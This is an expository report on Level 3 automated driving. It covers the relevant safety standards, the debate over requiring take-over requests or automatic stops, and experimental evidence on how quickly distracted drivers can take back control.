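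A burst tyre is not an electronic fault, so ISO 26262 mostly does not apply to it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, is more likely to apply. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Low sun that blinds a camera is a typical case, and the weakness in Uber's software is another. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that could trigger such hazards, including ones it did not know of at the start, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can reduce the risk by improving the system, restricting the operating conditions or handing over to the driver. A take-over request is therefore one possible remedy, and the manufacturer has to consider whether the driver can manage the handover.

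ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, where it differs sharply from J3016. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which Level 3 users slept, left the driver's seat or did not respond to requests. In J3016's classification, a sleeping user is still a fallback user, but one who performs the role badly. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to expect that some users will fall asleep and to address the risk in the design. A user too absorbed in a film to notice a burst tyre is at least as foreseeable.

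The technical report ISO/TR 21959-1 (ISO, 2020) sets out common concepts for describing a driver's state and performance, including during the change from automated to manual driving. These concepts help researchers compare their experiments. Because technical reports only provide information, this one cannot require a manufacturer to allow a certain take-over time.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product has to cover. The manufacturer must support its own safety claims, and an independent assessor checks the result. The standard does not set performance limits such as a ten-second wait.

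Under UL 4600, a manufacturer that relied on the user to notice a burst tyre would have to state that claim in writing and support it with evidence, for example from trials with people who were watching films. This is a much heavier burden than J3016 imposes. However, UL 4600 fits Level 3 imperfectly because it mainly covers products that operate without human supervision. A Level 3 system drives unsupervised most of the time and then suddenly needs a person to take over, and the hardest part of its safety case concerns that handover.

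ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is written specifically for Levels 3 and 4. It gives guidance on designing an automated driving system and checking its safety, and draws on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or when its members have not yet agreed on a full international standard.

### How to stop, and what happens afterwards

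ISO 23793 is the standard that deals most directly with automatic stops. Part 1, published in 2024, provides a framework for minimal-risk manoeuvres and covers stops within the car's lane. According to Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, a draft of Part 2 contains minimum requirements and test procedures for stopping on the hard shoulder. The standard describes how a system should carry out such a manoeuvre but does not specify which systems must be able to.

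A manoeuvre also needs a trigger. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 possible triggers and found that two broad groups, driving failures and the limits of the operating conditions, match those in ISO 23793-1. They added a third group for events the designers had not considered, such as unexpected passenger behaviour or unusual combinations of events. This group is the hardest for any standard to cover, because designers cannot easily program a system to recognise a situation they never thought of.

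They also found that the standards offer little guidance once the car has stopped. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover the period up to standstill. ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction before the car resumes its journey, but neither the standards nor the regulations they examined describe in detail how to get it back into traffic or off the road. The researchers are mainly concerned with cars that a remote operator helps after a stop. The gap also affects Level 3, because a user who did not answer the request may be ill or asleep, and the car may be standing in a live lane. Kröger and Brettin stress that even the least dangerous stop available may not be safe.

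### Who has to comply

| Standard | Does it require a take-over request? | Does it require an automatic stop? | Must anyone comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 (SAE International) | Part of the definition of Level 3, except for evident vehicle failures | Not at Level 3; part of the definition of Level 4 | No |
| ISO 26262 | Only if the manufacturer's safety concept relies on one | Only if the safety concept relies on one | Voluntary in the US; expected in Europe as proof of current good practice |
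| ISO 21448 | No; a handover is one way to reduce risk | No; a stop is another way | As for ISO 26262 |
| UL 4600 | No fixed rule; the manufacturer must justify its design | No fixed rule; the manufacturer must justify its design | Voluntary |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Guidance for Levels 3 and 4 | Guidance for Levels 3 and 4 | Voluntary |
| ISO 23793 | No; it concerns the manoeuvre | Describes how to perform one | Voluntary |

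Experts differ on how binding these standards are. Hua and colleagues call them voluntary and expect them to be especially important in the United States, which had no federal regulation for automated driving systems when they wrote. Kröger and Brettin, who work in Switzerland and Germany, call ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 mandatory for showing that a vehicle meets the current state of technology. Both descriptions can be right, because a manufacturer that ignores an optional standard may still have great difficulty persuading an approval authority that its car is safe.

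J3016 can also acquire legal force when a law uses its levels. One of its stated purposes is to help legislators decide which vehicles a law should cover. If a law allows the user of a "Level 3" car to look away from the road, the car's classification determines whether its user may do so. The manufacturer chooses the level, so the law also needs its own test of whether the take-over request and the safe stop work.

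## Why should such a system not be released, and what is said against that?

Because the voluntary standards leave so much to the manufacturer, anyone who wants a stricter requirement has to argue for it on its merits. The argument has five steps:

1. If a maker lets people look away from the road, they will look away.
2. Every driving system sometimes meets a situation that it cannot handle.
3. When that happens in a moving car, either a person or the system has to act within seconds to prevent a crash.
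4. Nobody can count on a person who is looking away, and who has had no warning, to act in time.
5. The system must therefore warn the person early enough or make the car safe by itself.

A maker should not release a system that can neither request a take-over nor make a safe stop reliably, but this follows only if we also assume that a maker may not expose the public to a danger it knows about and cannot control, even if the product does some good on average. Most of the disagreement about silent failures is about that assumption.

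The second and third steps are hard to dispute. Google's trial of such a system with its own employees supports the first. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Car Makers Take a Dangerous Turn*, the volunteers soon stopped paying attention and turned to their phones and video games, they needed many seconds to re-engage when the car asked them to, and Google gave up the approach. Researchers have tested the fourth step, a claim about human performance, in experiments on distracted drivers.

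The fifth step requires a warning that works. An inspector who checked only whether a warning exists could approve the alert in Uber's test car, which came 0.2 seconds before the impact, or Tesla's silent "FSD Degraded" message. A take-over request works only if the system detects its limit, leaves the person enough time, gets their attention and keeps the car under control until they are driving. To check this, an inspector needs data on how often the system succeeds at each of these.

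### Koopman's analysis of the Level 3 definition

Philip Koopman, an American engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, made the best-known case of this kind in August 2021. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* he argues that a car that does no more than meet the J3016 definition of Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be acceptably safe. He accepts that it might be safe if its maker adds what the definition leaves out.

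For Level 2, the missing part is effective driver monitoring. Koopman does not prescribe a technology, because in 2021 nobody had shown that eye tracking or anything else worked on a large scale.

Koopman objects that Level 3 systems guarantee only a few seconds' notice before switching off, and may give none after an "evident" vehicle failure. If a wheel fell off in fast rush-hour traffic, the person in the driver's seat would feel the thump, but would still have to take hold of the steering wheel, look up and work out where the other cars were. Koopman thinks the car would almost certainly hit one of them first. He also doubts that ordinary drivers recognise failures an engineer would call evident, because he has seen people keep driving with smoke pouring from the back of the car.

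He offers three ways to make a Level 3 car safe. One is driver monitoring that still works when the person takes no part in the driving. He expects this to be harder than at Level 2 because the person has even less to do, though it would help if the system warned of every failure, including those in the rest of the vehicle. This approach also has a commercial problem that he does not discuss. Much of what a Level 3 buyer pays for is being able to do something like watch a film, which is hardly possible for someone who must stay alert enough to cope with a lost wheel.

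Another way is to guarantee at least an in-lane stop. Under Koopman's conditions for this, the car must always be able to stop in its lane if it cannot reach a better place, the operating conditions must make such a stop acceptably safe, and the system must detect and respond to every failure that matters for driving, even if the user is asleep. He thought the UN regulation for automated lane keeping was more or less heading this way. At the time it covered only traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where the cars behind are also slow. It now allows up to 130 km/h, and Koopman had already written that ten seconds would clearly be too short for complex situations at higher speeds.

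The remaining option is to build a Level 4 system. Koopman warns against expecting too much from the label, since a car that pulled over every kilometre and waited for someone to drive it back into traffic could qualify as Level 4. If the driver is asleep, the car may have to wait in a breakdown lane until the driver wakes up, and a breakdown lane is a poor place to wait.

Koopman reasons from the wording of a definition and from general knowledge of human behaviour, without crash data. This is enough to show that a "Level 3" label does not assure safety, because the definition permits designs that almost anyone would reject. But we cannot infer from it how dangerous a particular Level 3 car is, since its maker may have gone well beyond the minimum.

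### If the driver is supposed to be watching

Makers of Level 2 systems can reply that the argument's first step is wrong because they never let the driver look away. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) says that "the driver is in control of the vehicle at all times" and has agreed to monitor the system. A driver watching the road can see a red light or a barrier without being told. Tesla cites a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot, its older Level 2 system, ran a stop sign while pressing the accelerator to go faster than the system allowed. He later testified that he had been "highly aware" that driving safely was still his responsibility.

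That testimony is good evidence that he understood his role, but he still ran the stop sign. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, says that even drivers who understand a system's limits let their minds wander, because waiting for a problem is harder than driving (quoted in Seymour, 2022, *L3 ALKS*).

Many drivers do not understand the limits of these systems. *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self driving*, from CBT News, reports on an IIHS survey of 600 regular users. In the survey, 53 per cent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of those with Nissan's ProPilot Assist. Drivers who feel this way may still watch the road, and the three groups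 may differ in other respects, but the figures are too high for a maker to assume that its drivers are watching.

Better software can make this worse. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman argues that if a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will stay ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped correctly at 999 signs in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the next. In Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, which evaluates new cars, praises Tesla's progress but expects an error at some point, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would then have to catch one or two errors a month, with nothing to do in between.

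Even an attentive driver cannot see some of the system's limits, as Tesla's crashes in poor visibility suggest. Koopman therefore wants the car to detect such conditions itself, alert the driver and disengage in an orderly way, which is close to a take-over request for Level 2.

So the objection succeeds only where the maker can show that its drivers supervise, and few could in 2024. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated the safeguards of the first 14 systems against misuse and inattention as acceptable in one case, marginal in two and poor in 11. A system with effective monitoring, and with warnings about limits the driver cannot see, could do without a full Level 3 handover. If drivers routinely look away, the argument applies to the system whatever its level. Burke Robertson (2024) argues that makers who have spent years winning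 drivers' trust in automation should share the liability when that trust turns out to be misplaced.

### Whether to skip Level 3

Other critics think the requirement is too weak. They consider a handover so hazardous that even a good take-over request does not make Level 3 worth releasing. If they are right, the fifth step should require a car that makes itself safe instead of offering makers a choice.

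He Xiaopeng, head of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, told a Beijing conference in October 2026 that Level 3 shifts responsibility without improving safety, and that the industry should go directly from Level 2 to Level 4 (凤凰网, *小鹏汽车CEO何小鹏：L4落地最早或于2028年下半年*, 2026). *L3能不能跳过?* (天天值得买, 2026) describes similar views from others in China. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, says that a driver who has to step in at short notice only adds to the trouble, and that the machine should guarantee safety to the end. Shen Shaojie, head of the driving-software company Zhuoyu, says that a system that can manage for ten seconds without help is already close to Level 4.

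Gill Pratt, then head of the Toyota Research Institute, made much the same point in 2017. He said in the institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* that a Level 3 system must give enough warning and never miss a situation that requires a warning. To give 15 seconds of warning at 65 mph, it would have to spot trouble about 1,500 feet (450 metres) ahead. He concluded that Level 3 might be as difficult as Level 4.

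Pratt's calculation holds for a fixed obstacle such as a closed lane. If a sensor fails or the lane lines fade, there is no distance to measure, and the car needs enough spare capability to keep going for 15 seconds. Even when the obstacle is a closed lane, the car can stop instead of waiting for a person to take over. Braking at 4 m/s², it can stop from 65 mph in about 106 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. If it sees the closure 200 metres ahead, it has too little time for a 15-second handover but enough room to stop safely, provided that the traffic behind can stop as well.

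The handover also allows a driver to believe wrongly that the car is driving, an error that would not exist if one party always drove. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's system for years when he made this mistake, bent down to pick up his phone and crashed into oncoming traffic. His car was Level 2, but a Level 3 user could make the same mistake after taking back control.

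Jin Yuzhi, who runs Huawei's car-technology company Yinwang, is the most prominent defender of Level 3. He says Level 4 must be at least ten times as safe as a human driver, which requires data nobody has yet. He also says customers, regulators and insurers need time to adjust. Gasgoo's *Huawei Qiankun's Jin Yuzhi Reiterates Stance* (2026) reports his view that current technology cannot support fully unmanned driving. Level 3 would let makers gather evidence while someone is still in the driver's seat.

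Jin describes Level 3 as automated driving under supervision, but a Level 3 user is not supervising. Someone watching a film can help when the system reports a limit, but is almost no protection when the system misses one, and those are the failures a maker most needs to discover. If Huawei wants a person to catch them, it needs trained drivers who watch the road.

Skipping Level 3 also has a drawback. He Xiaopeng expects Level 4 technology in the second half of 2028 at the earliest and thinks governments will allow it in stages until 2032. He concedes that driving 10,000 or 100,000 km between safety interventions is still a huge challenge. Until then, his customers would be using Level 2 systems, and as these improve, drivers would have more reason to stop watching them. Both men also have products to sell, so neither is a neutral judge.

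The commercial evidence supports the sceptics more than the safety evidence does. In Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* (2026), John Krafcik, a former head of Waymo, says of Level 3 that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". The consultancy McKinsey estimates that developing a motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as Level 2 for city streets. Stellantis has shelved its programme, but Ford plans an eyes-off system for affordable electric cars from 2028. High cost is not a reason for a regulator to keep a company out of the market, though it is a reason for the company to stay out.

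Sergio Savaresi, a professor of automatic control in Milan, told Seymour that a good Level 3 system should be able to stop the car safely whenever the driver cannot take over in a critical situation. He adds that people who rarely drive may become as unpractised as new licence holders. His position is a compromise that keeps Level 3 but requires a safeguard besides the take-over request. That seems right for any system whose users may be asleep, since no request is sure to wake them.

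### Fewer crashes overall

Elon Musk argues for early release because delay also kills people. In 2016 he wrote that partial automation was already much safer than a person driving alone "when used correctly", and that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press (Nextgov's *Two Big Questions for Elon Musk* (2016)). Tesla called withholding such systems "morally indefensible" in a 2024 statement. On this view, a system that sometimes fails without warning should still be sold if it prevents more crashes than it causes.

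Tesla reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, and one per 1.40 million miles in Teslas whose drivers were not using it. But drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where all cars crash less often per mile, so the comparison is weak evidence of what Autopilot itself contributes. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied insurance claims and found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, although features that warn the driver or brake in an emergency did reduce claims. Musk's claim also concerns drivers who use the system correctly, which at Level 2 means watching the road, so it cannot justify a system whose users look away.

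Suppose, though, that the benefit is real. How many silent failures would cancel it? The following numbers are invented. Without the system, a fleet of cars has 1,000 serious crashes per billion kilometres. The system prevents 30 per cent of them, or 300. It also fails silently from time to time, and some share of these failures ends in a serious crash. The benefit disappears when

silent failures × share that end in a crash = 300.

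That share depends heavily on what the person in the seat is doing.

| Person in the driver's seat (invented figures) | Silent failures that end in a serious crash | Failures per billion km that cancel the benefit | One failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 5% | 6,000 | 167,000 km |
| Looking away now and then | 20% | 1,500 | 667,000 km |
| Watching a film | 60% | 500 | 2 million km |

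In this example, the software has to be twelve times as reliable for the film viewer as for the attentive driver to break even. If crashes after a silent failure do twice as much harm as ordinary ones, because nobody brakes, the film viewer's limit becomes one failure every 4 million km. The automation should also be compared with the best alternative. If emergency braking alone would have prevented 200 of the 300 crashes, only the other 100 count as a benefit of the automation, and the original limit of 2 million km rises to 6 million.

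Rates like these can in principle be measured. To be 95 per cent confident that silent failures occur less than once per 2 million km, a maker needs about 6 million km without one, which a large fleet can drive in days. But silent failures are hard to count because they trigger no alert, and the maker may never learn of those that end harmlessly.

Even if a system prevents as many serious crashes as it causes, or more, whether it should be released also depends on how much safer its maker could make it. Suppose a system has 400 silent failures per billion kilometres and its users watch films. Over that distance, it prevents 300 serious crashes and causes 240, a net gain of 60. A warning that catches half of those failures in time would reduce the crashes it causes to 120 and triple the net gain to 180. Musk's argument supports releasing the system without the warning only if adding it is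 impossible or would take too long. If the maker can add it at moderate cost, "better than no system" is a weak excuse for leaving it out.

The objection is still serious in one case: when sound data show a net benefit and nobody knows how to build a reliable warning or stop, a strict requirement leads to more deaths. Anyone who still defends the requirement has to hold that deaths caused by a machine matter more than deaths the machine would have prevented. Pratt observes that the public does react this way, and doubts that people would accept a machine that halved America's 35,000 road deaths a year. But that is a prediction about public opinion and does not show that the reaction is right.

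### Failures that the system does not notice

The last objection is that the requirement is impossible to meet, because no system can warn of a failure it does not detect. The Autopian's *Level 3 Autonomy Is Confusing Garbage* argues that there is no guarantee that an automated system will always detect when it needs help. An unnamed engineer at a large carmaker told the magazine that Level 3 was "potentially incredibly dangerous" and that "everyone is just guessing" about how to build it.

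This is logically correct, and it also applies to the automatic stop. But the same engineer describes limits that a system can detect quite well. When lane markings disappear, most systems can extrapolate the lane for 50 to 120 metres, which gives about three seconds of safe driving. With satellite positioning and a car ahead to follow, this can increase to 30 seconds. Sensors can also detect when dirt or weather is blocking them.

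An invented example shows how much the undetected cases matter. A system reaches its limits 10,000 times, fails to detect this 100 times, and issues 9,900 take-over requests. Users fail to answer 5 per cent of the requests, or 495, and the automatic stop fails in a tenth of those cases, about 50. If every answered request ends well, there are about 150 dangerous outcomes, of which 100 come from missed detection. The maker could reduce the total to about 125 by halving the failure rate of the stop, or to about 100 by halving the missed detections.

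Makers can reduce the misses by adding an independent check that does not share the main system's blind spots. Volvo's own emergency braking might have played that role in Tempe. Makers can also use software to restrict the system to roads and weather that it handles well. IIHS recommended such restrictions for partial automation in 2016, according to its *On vehicle automation federal regulators have some catching up to do*.

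Neither measure eliminates the misses, but a regulator can set a maximum rate of unwarned failures for the conditions in which the system operates, and require the maker to show evidence that its cars stay below it. Perfect detection is too strict a requirement because it would ban every automated car, including Level 4 robotaxis, which can also fail to recognise a closed road. But if the car only had to be capable of issuing take-over requests, the regulator would have to approve even one that hardly ever issues them when they are needed.

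## Can a distracted person take over in time?

In most experiments, people who are reading, playing a game or watching a video begin to steer or brake about two to four seconds after a take-over request. UN Regulation 157 normally gives them at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. That seems to leave time to spare, but beginning to steer or brake is only part of taking over, and some people are much slower than average. Most of the evidence also comes from driving simulators, where a slow response cannot hurt anyone.

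### From the alert to stable driving

A person playing a game on a tablet when the alert sounds has to notice the alert and understand that it means "drive". They then have to look up, put the tablet down, take hold of the wheel and find the pedals. They have to work out where the other vehicles are, decide whether to brake, steer or carry on, and do so without swerving or hitting anything. In *The automation effect*, Pipkorn (2020) groups these steps into a preparation phase, which ends when the driver first acts, and a second phase, in which the driver deals with the situation and steadies the car.

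Researchers most often report the take-over time, which covers only the preparation phase, but they end it at different points. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) ends it at the driver's first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent. Other researchers end it when the driver's hands are back on the wheel or the driver presses a button. Drivers take about the same time to do this in any traffic situation, perhaps because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex, but they take longer to act deliberately when the scene is harder to understand.

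A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly. Someone who swerves into the next lane after 1.5 seconds without checking the mirror scores better on take-over time than someone who looks first and changes lane safely after three seconds. Quick responses can go with abrupt braking, large sideways movements and smaller safety margins, according to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026).

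Recordings from real roads show that the risk of a collision can keep rising after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 systems. They examined 6,206 in which the car stayed in its lane or behind another vehicle. Of the drivers who braked or steered, 65.6 per cent began before the system disengaged, so most were probably already watching. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the car came closer to a collision, measured by the time left until impact, in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

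This is partly mechanical, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. But it means a system's duty of care should not end when it disengages. A Level 3 user who has just looked up from a film would probably need longer to reopen the gap than these drivers did.

### How long people take

An analysis of 129 studies found average take-over times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. This is the widest range that Liang and colleagues report in their later review of 100 articles from 2010 to 2025. Individuals vary even more than these group averages. In one experiment on non-urgent take-overs that Wang and Zhou cite, individual times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

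A person who responds slowly in such an experiment might have been able to respond faster, because people tend to take more time when they have more. In another experiment in the review, drivers responded in an average of 2.07 seconds when they had three seconds and 3.47 seconds when they had eleven.

The following averages come from three of the experiments in the review. Only figures within the same row are comparable, because the experiments differed in urgency and kind of alert.

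| What differed | Other conditions | Average take-over time |
|---|---|---|
| Light or dense traffic | Young drivers, no other task | 2.58 s or 3.52 s |
| No task or a phone conversation | Young drivers, light traffic | 2.58 s or 2.76 s |
| Young or older drivers | No other task, light traffic | 2.58 s or 2.41 s |
| Young or older drivers | Reading, light traffic, low urgency | 3.61 s or 4.33 s |
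| Visual alert alone or with vibration | Watching a video, light traffic | 2.42 s or 1.88 s |

Dense traffic slowed people by almost a second, probably because they had more to take in before they could act. The phone conversation made little difference. Holding a device seems to matter more, since people in the analysis of 129 studies responded faster when they were not holding one. They also responded faster when the situation was urgent and when the alert combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. That analysis found no consistent effect of age, which fits the contradictory results in the table.

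Tiredness can affect how well people drive after taking over. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers had five seconds to take over. Tired drivers braked harder than alert ones, steered along less suitable paths and ran a higher risk of crashing. A rule based only on the first touch of the wheel could miss these differences.

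Liang also ran a simulator experiment for this doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, with 57 drivers aged 18 to 72. Each driver took over nine times on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit. While the car drove itself, they did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty, in traffic ranging from zero to 20 vehicles per kilometre. The car beeped and displayed a take-over request seven seconds before it would have hit two crashed vehicles.

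Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. The harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision but had no clear effect on how hard they braked or steered.

Liang excluded 16 of the 513 take-overs because the driver had taken over before the request or had not pressed the button that switched to manual control. This is reasonable in a study of response times, but on a real road, a driver who forgets to press the button has not taken over, even if they grasp the wheel quickly.

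### How much time to allow

The time budget has to cover the manoeuvre as well as the take-over time. Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, tested this in a simulator with 83 young drivers. The drivers faced a stationary car on a motorway at 130 km/h, a motorway exit at 50 km/h, and a right turn at a country junction where a pedestrian was crossing. One group always had seven seconds, and the others had four to six. Seven seconds suited two of the three situations. In an earlier study with eight seconds and simpler situations, drivers put off responding because they had time to spare.

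Experiments often give drivers 7 seconds' notice, but the recommendations that Liang and colleagues compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, they leave 6 seconds after a take-over time of 2.65 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because the researchers had different aims. One team asked older people for their preference, and they chose 45 seconds over 15. Another team wanted take-overs to be efficient as well as safe, and accepted 10 seconds. Drivers who get very long notice and cannot see a problem ahead may also dismiss the request as a false alarm.

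Liang therefore proposes a time budget that adapts to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver will need, then add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. Someone likely to need seven seconds would get 12.3. The buffers are based on how much time drivers in the experiment said they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and those who had taken five seconds to respond wanted about 10.4 in total.

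The idea is sensible, but the proposed rule is not ready for use. A driver with a predicted take-over time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 would get only 8.4. The thesis also puts the switch between the two buffers at three seconds in one chapter and at two in another. More seriously, the prediction is weak. Liang's best model explained about 14 per cent of the variation in take-over times and was wrong by 0.94 seconds on average. Its main input was a questionnaire that drivers filled in after each take-over, so a car could not have the answers in advance. Liang suggests using cameras that track the driver's gaze instead.

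Liang also concludes that a buffer of more than five seconds brings little further benefit. But everyone had the same seven seconds of warning, so only people who responded within two seconds had that much time left. The experiment therefore compared people who responded quickly with people who responded slowly, and cannot show how a slow responder would have done with a longer warning.

### What share would miss a ten-second budget?

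Published averages allow a rough estimate. In one of the experiments in the table above, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. The traffic was light and the situation was not urgent. Take-over times usually have a long tail on the slow side, so assume that they follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. Its two parameters are

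σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) ≈ 0.166, so σ ≈ 0.407

μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.383

The ten-second limit then lies (ln(10) − 1.383) / 0.407 ≈ 2.26 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. About 1.2 per cent of drivers, or one in 84, take longer than ten seconds.

If the times themselves followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, only 0.1 per cent would exceed the limit. We cannot tell from the average and standard deviation which curve is right, but the choice changes this share by a factor of about twelve. Several experiments have found the long tail of slow responses, which favours the higher figure.

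In that figure, everyone who begins to steer or brake within ten seconds counts as a success. If the driver must also finish the manoeuvre within the ten seconds, they must begin earlier. The next table uses the same method and adds the younger readers, who averaged 3.61 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.79.

| Time needed for the manoeuvre | Driver must begin within | Older readers who are too late | Younger readers who are too late |
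|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 s | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 s | 7 s | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| 5 s | 5 s | 29% | 18% |

A driver who begins to take over too late may still avoid a crash, because the system may already be slowing down and many requests come when the road ahead is clear. But the table shows that a comfortable margin disappears quickly when the driver has to do something difficult.

The average take-over time is a poor guide to safety because a few very slow people barely change it. If one reader in every hundred were so drowsy that they needed 15 seconds, the average for the older group would rise from 4.33 to 4.44 seconds, a difference too small for most experiments to detect. But the share who take longer than ten seconds would nearly double, from 1.2 to 2.2 per cent. In a million requests, about 22,000 cars would still have no driver after ten seconds, and the safety of the people in them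 would depend on the automatic stop.

Measuring directly how often drivers are too slow takes far more people than measuring their average time. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of drivers miss the limit, a researcher would need to test about 300 drivers and find that all of them meet it. Nine take-overs by the same person do not count as nine drivers, since someone who is slow once is likely to be slow again. Liang notes that samples in this field are often smaller than 200.

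### With and without a request

Pipkorn, at Chalmers University of Technology, studied one group of drivers who got a take-over request and another who did not. Both experiments used a real car on a test track.

In the first, 76 people supervised a car that steered and kept its distance by itself. After half an hour, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the road. The test car gave no warning and did not steer around it. About a third of the drivers hit the object. (In the larger experiment from which these 76 drivers came, the figure was 28 per cent.)

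The drivers who crashed had been looking at the road, and all but one of the 76 drivers were visibly surprised. Those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object. Some of them never put their hands on the wheel, and others did so too late. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel throughout did not change how many crashed or how early they steered.

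In the second experiment, 17 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove. Five to six seconds after a take-over request, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed roadworks marked with cones. All 17 took over and none hit a cone. They drove about as well as they had manually, whether the automation had been on for a short or a longer period. It was never on for more than about 15 minutes.

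Distracted people who got a warning thus did better than attentive people who got none. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each of the 17 warned drivers had had a one-in-three chance of crashing, the probability that none would crash would be about one in a thousand. But the warned drivers also went through the same roadworks three times, while the unwarned drivers met an unexpected object. And with only 17 drivers, even a true crash rate of 16 per cent would leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no crashes. All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, although not on automated driving.

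The first experiment weakens the argument that a Level 2 driver who watches the road does not need a warning. These drivers were watching, and many still waited for the car to act. An alert that the car would not act might have corrected the misunderstanding, although Pipkorn did not test one in that situation.

### Warning people earlier

The second group may also have done well because the request came before they could see the roadworks. In several earlier simulator studies, the request and the hazard appeared at the same time. A distracted participant then had to put down a tablet while the hazard got closer, whereas someone already driving could react at once. Pipkorn argues that some of the poor driving in those studies may have come from this delay rather than from any lasting effect of automation on the driver's mind. If so, an earlier request could prevent much of it.

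A car can also give two warnings, one to get the driver's attention and one to make them act. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) used this design for tunnels in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, which tested how professional driving assessors handle take-overs. A screen turned orange and a sound played. If the participant did not take over, the screen turned red.

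How early the first warning should come depends on what we want the driver to be able to do. A 2024 on-road experiment cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that people who have taken over can need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving. At 100 km/h a car travels more than 400 metres in that time. The 15-second figure is based on where people look, and they may well be able to avoid an obstacle sooner, as the 17 drivers on the test track did. Still, someone who takes the wheel after three seconds may spend the next twelve paying less attention to the road than usual, in traffic that has become too difficult for the system.

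To give an earlier warning, the car must also detect hazards from further away, as Gill Pratt pointed out. At 120 km/h, it must detect a blocked lane from 233 metres away to give seven seconds' notice. Liang suggests that messages from other vehicles or from the road could extend this range. Early warnings will also be wrong more often, because the system has less information about distant hazards, and people learn to ignore false alarms.

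Tanshi and Söffker found that drivers in one group took longer to take over when they were also shown a picture of the hazard's location. This extra information may still lead to a better decision, as long as the time allowed for the take-over includes the time needed to read it.

### Simulators, disguised drivers and real cars

In a simulator, researchers can put every participant in the same emergency without danger. Simulators are therefore good for comparing alerts, but less reliable for measuring how many seconds people need to take over. Pipkorn notes that simulator studies often show the right direction of an effect but not its right size. People have responded faster on real roads than in simulators, according to a study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, and they also get faster with practice.

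Simulator studies may therefore overstate the average time drivers need to take over, while understating how long the slowest drivers need. Participants have usually just practised taking over, know that somebody is observing them and spend only an hour or two in the simulator. An owner who has used a system every day for a year without trouble may be more deeply absorbed in a film, or asleep.

In a "Wizard of Oz" car, a hidden person drives while the participant experiences the car as automated. In Pipkorn's Volvo, this person sat in the back with a second steering wheel and pedals. This brings the experiment closer to real driving, because the participant feels real movement and sees real traffic or a real track. But the hidden driver does not make the mistakes that software makes, and the researcher decides when the request comes. Researchers can therefore measure how people respond to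 a good request, but not how often a real system would fail to issue one.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues used this method in real traffic jams, with eight Dutch assessors who train driving examiners. The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind the real driver, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road ahead. Although they were free to look away whenever the simulated system was on, they generally kept watching the traffic and stayed ready to take over. They wanted to know why a request had come and saw a need to step in early to keep traffic flowing.

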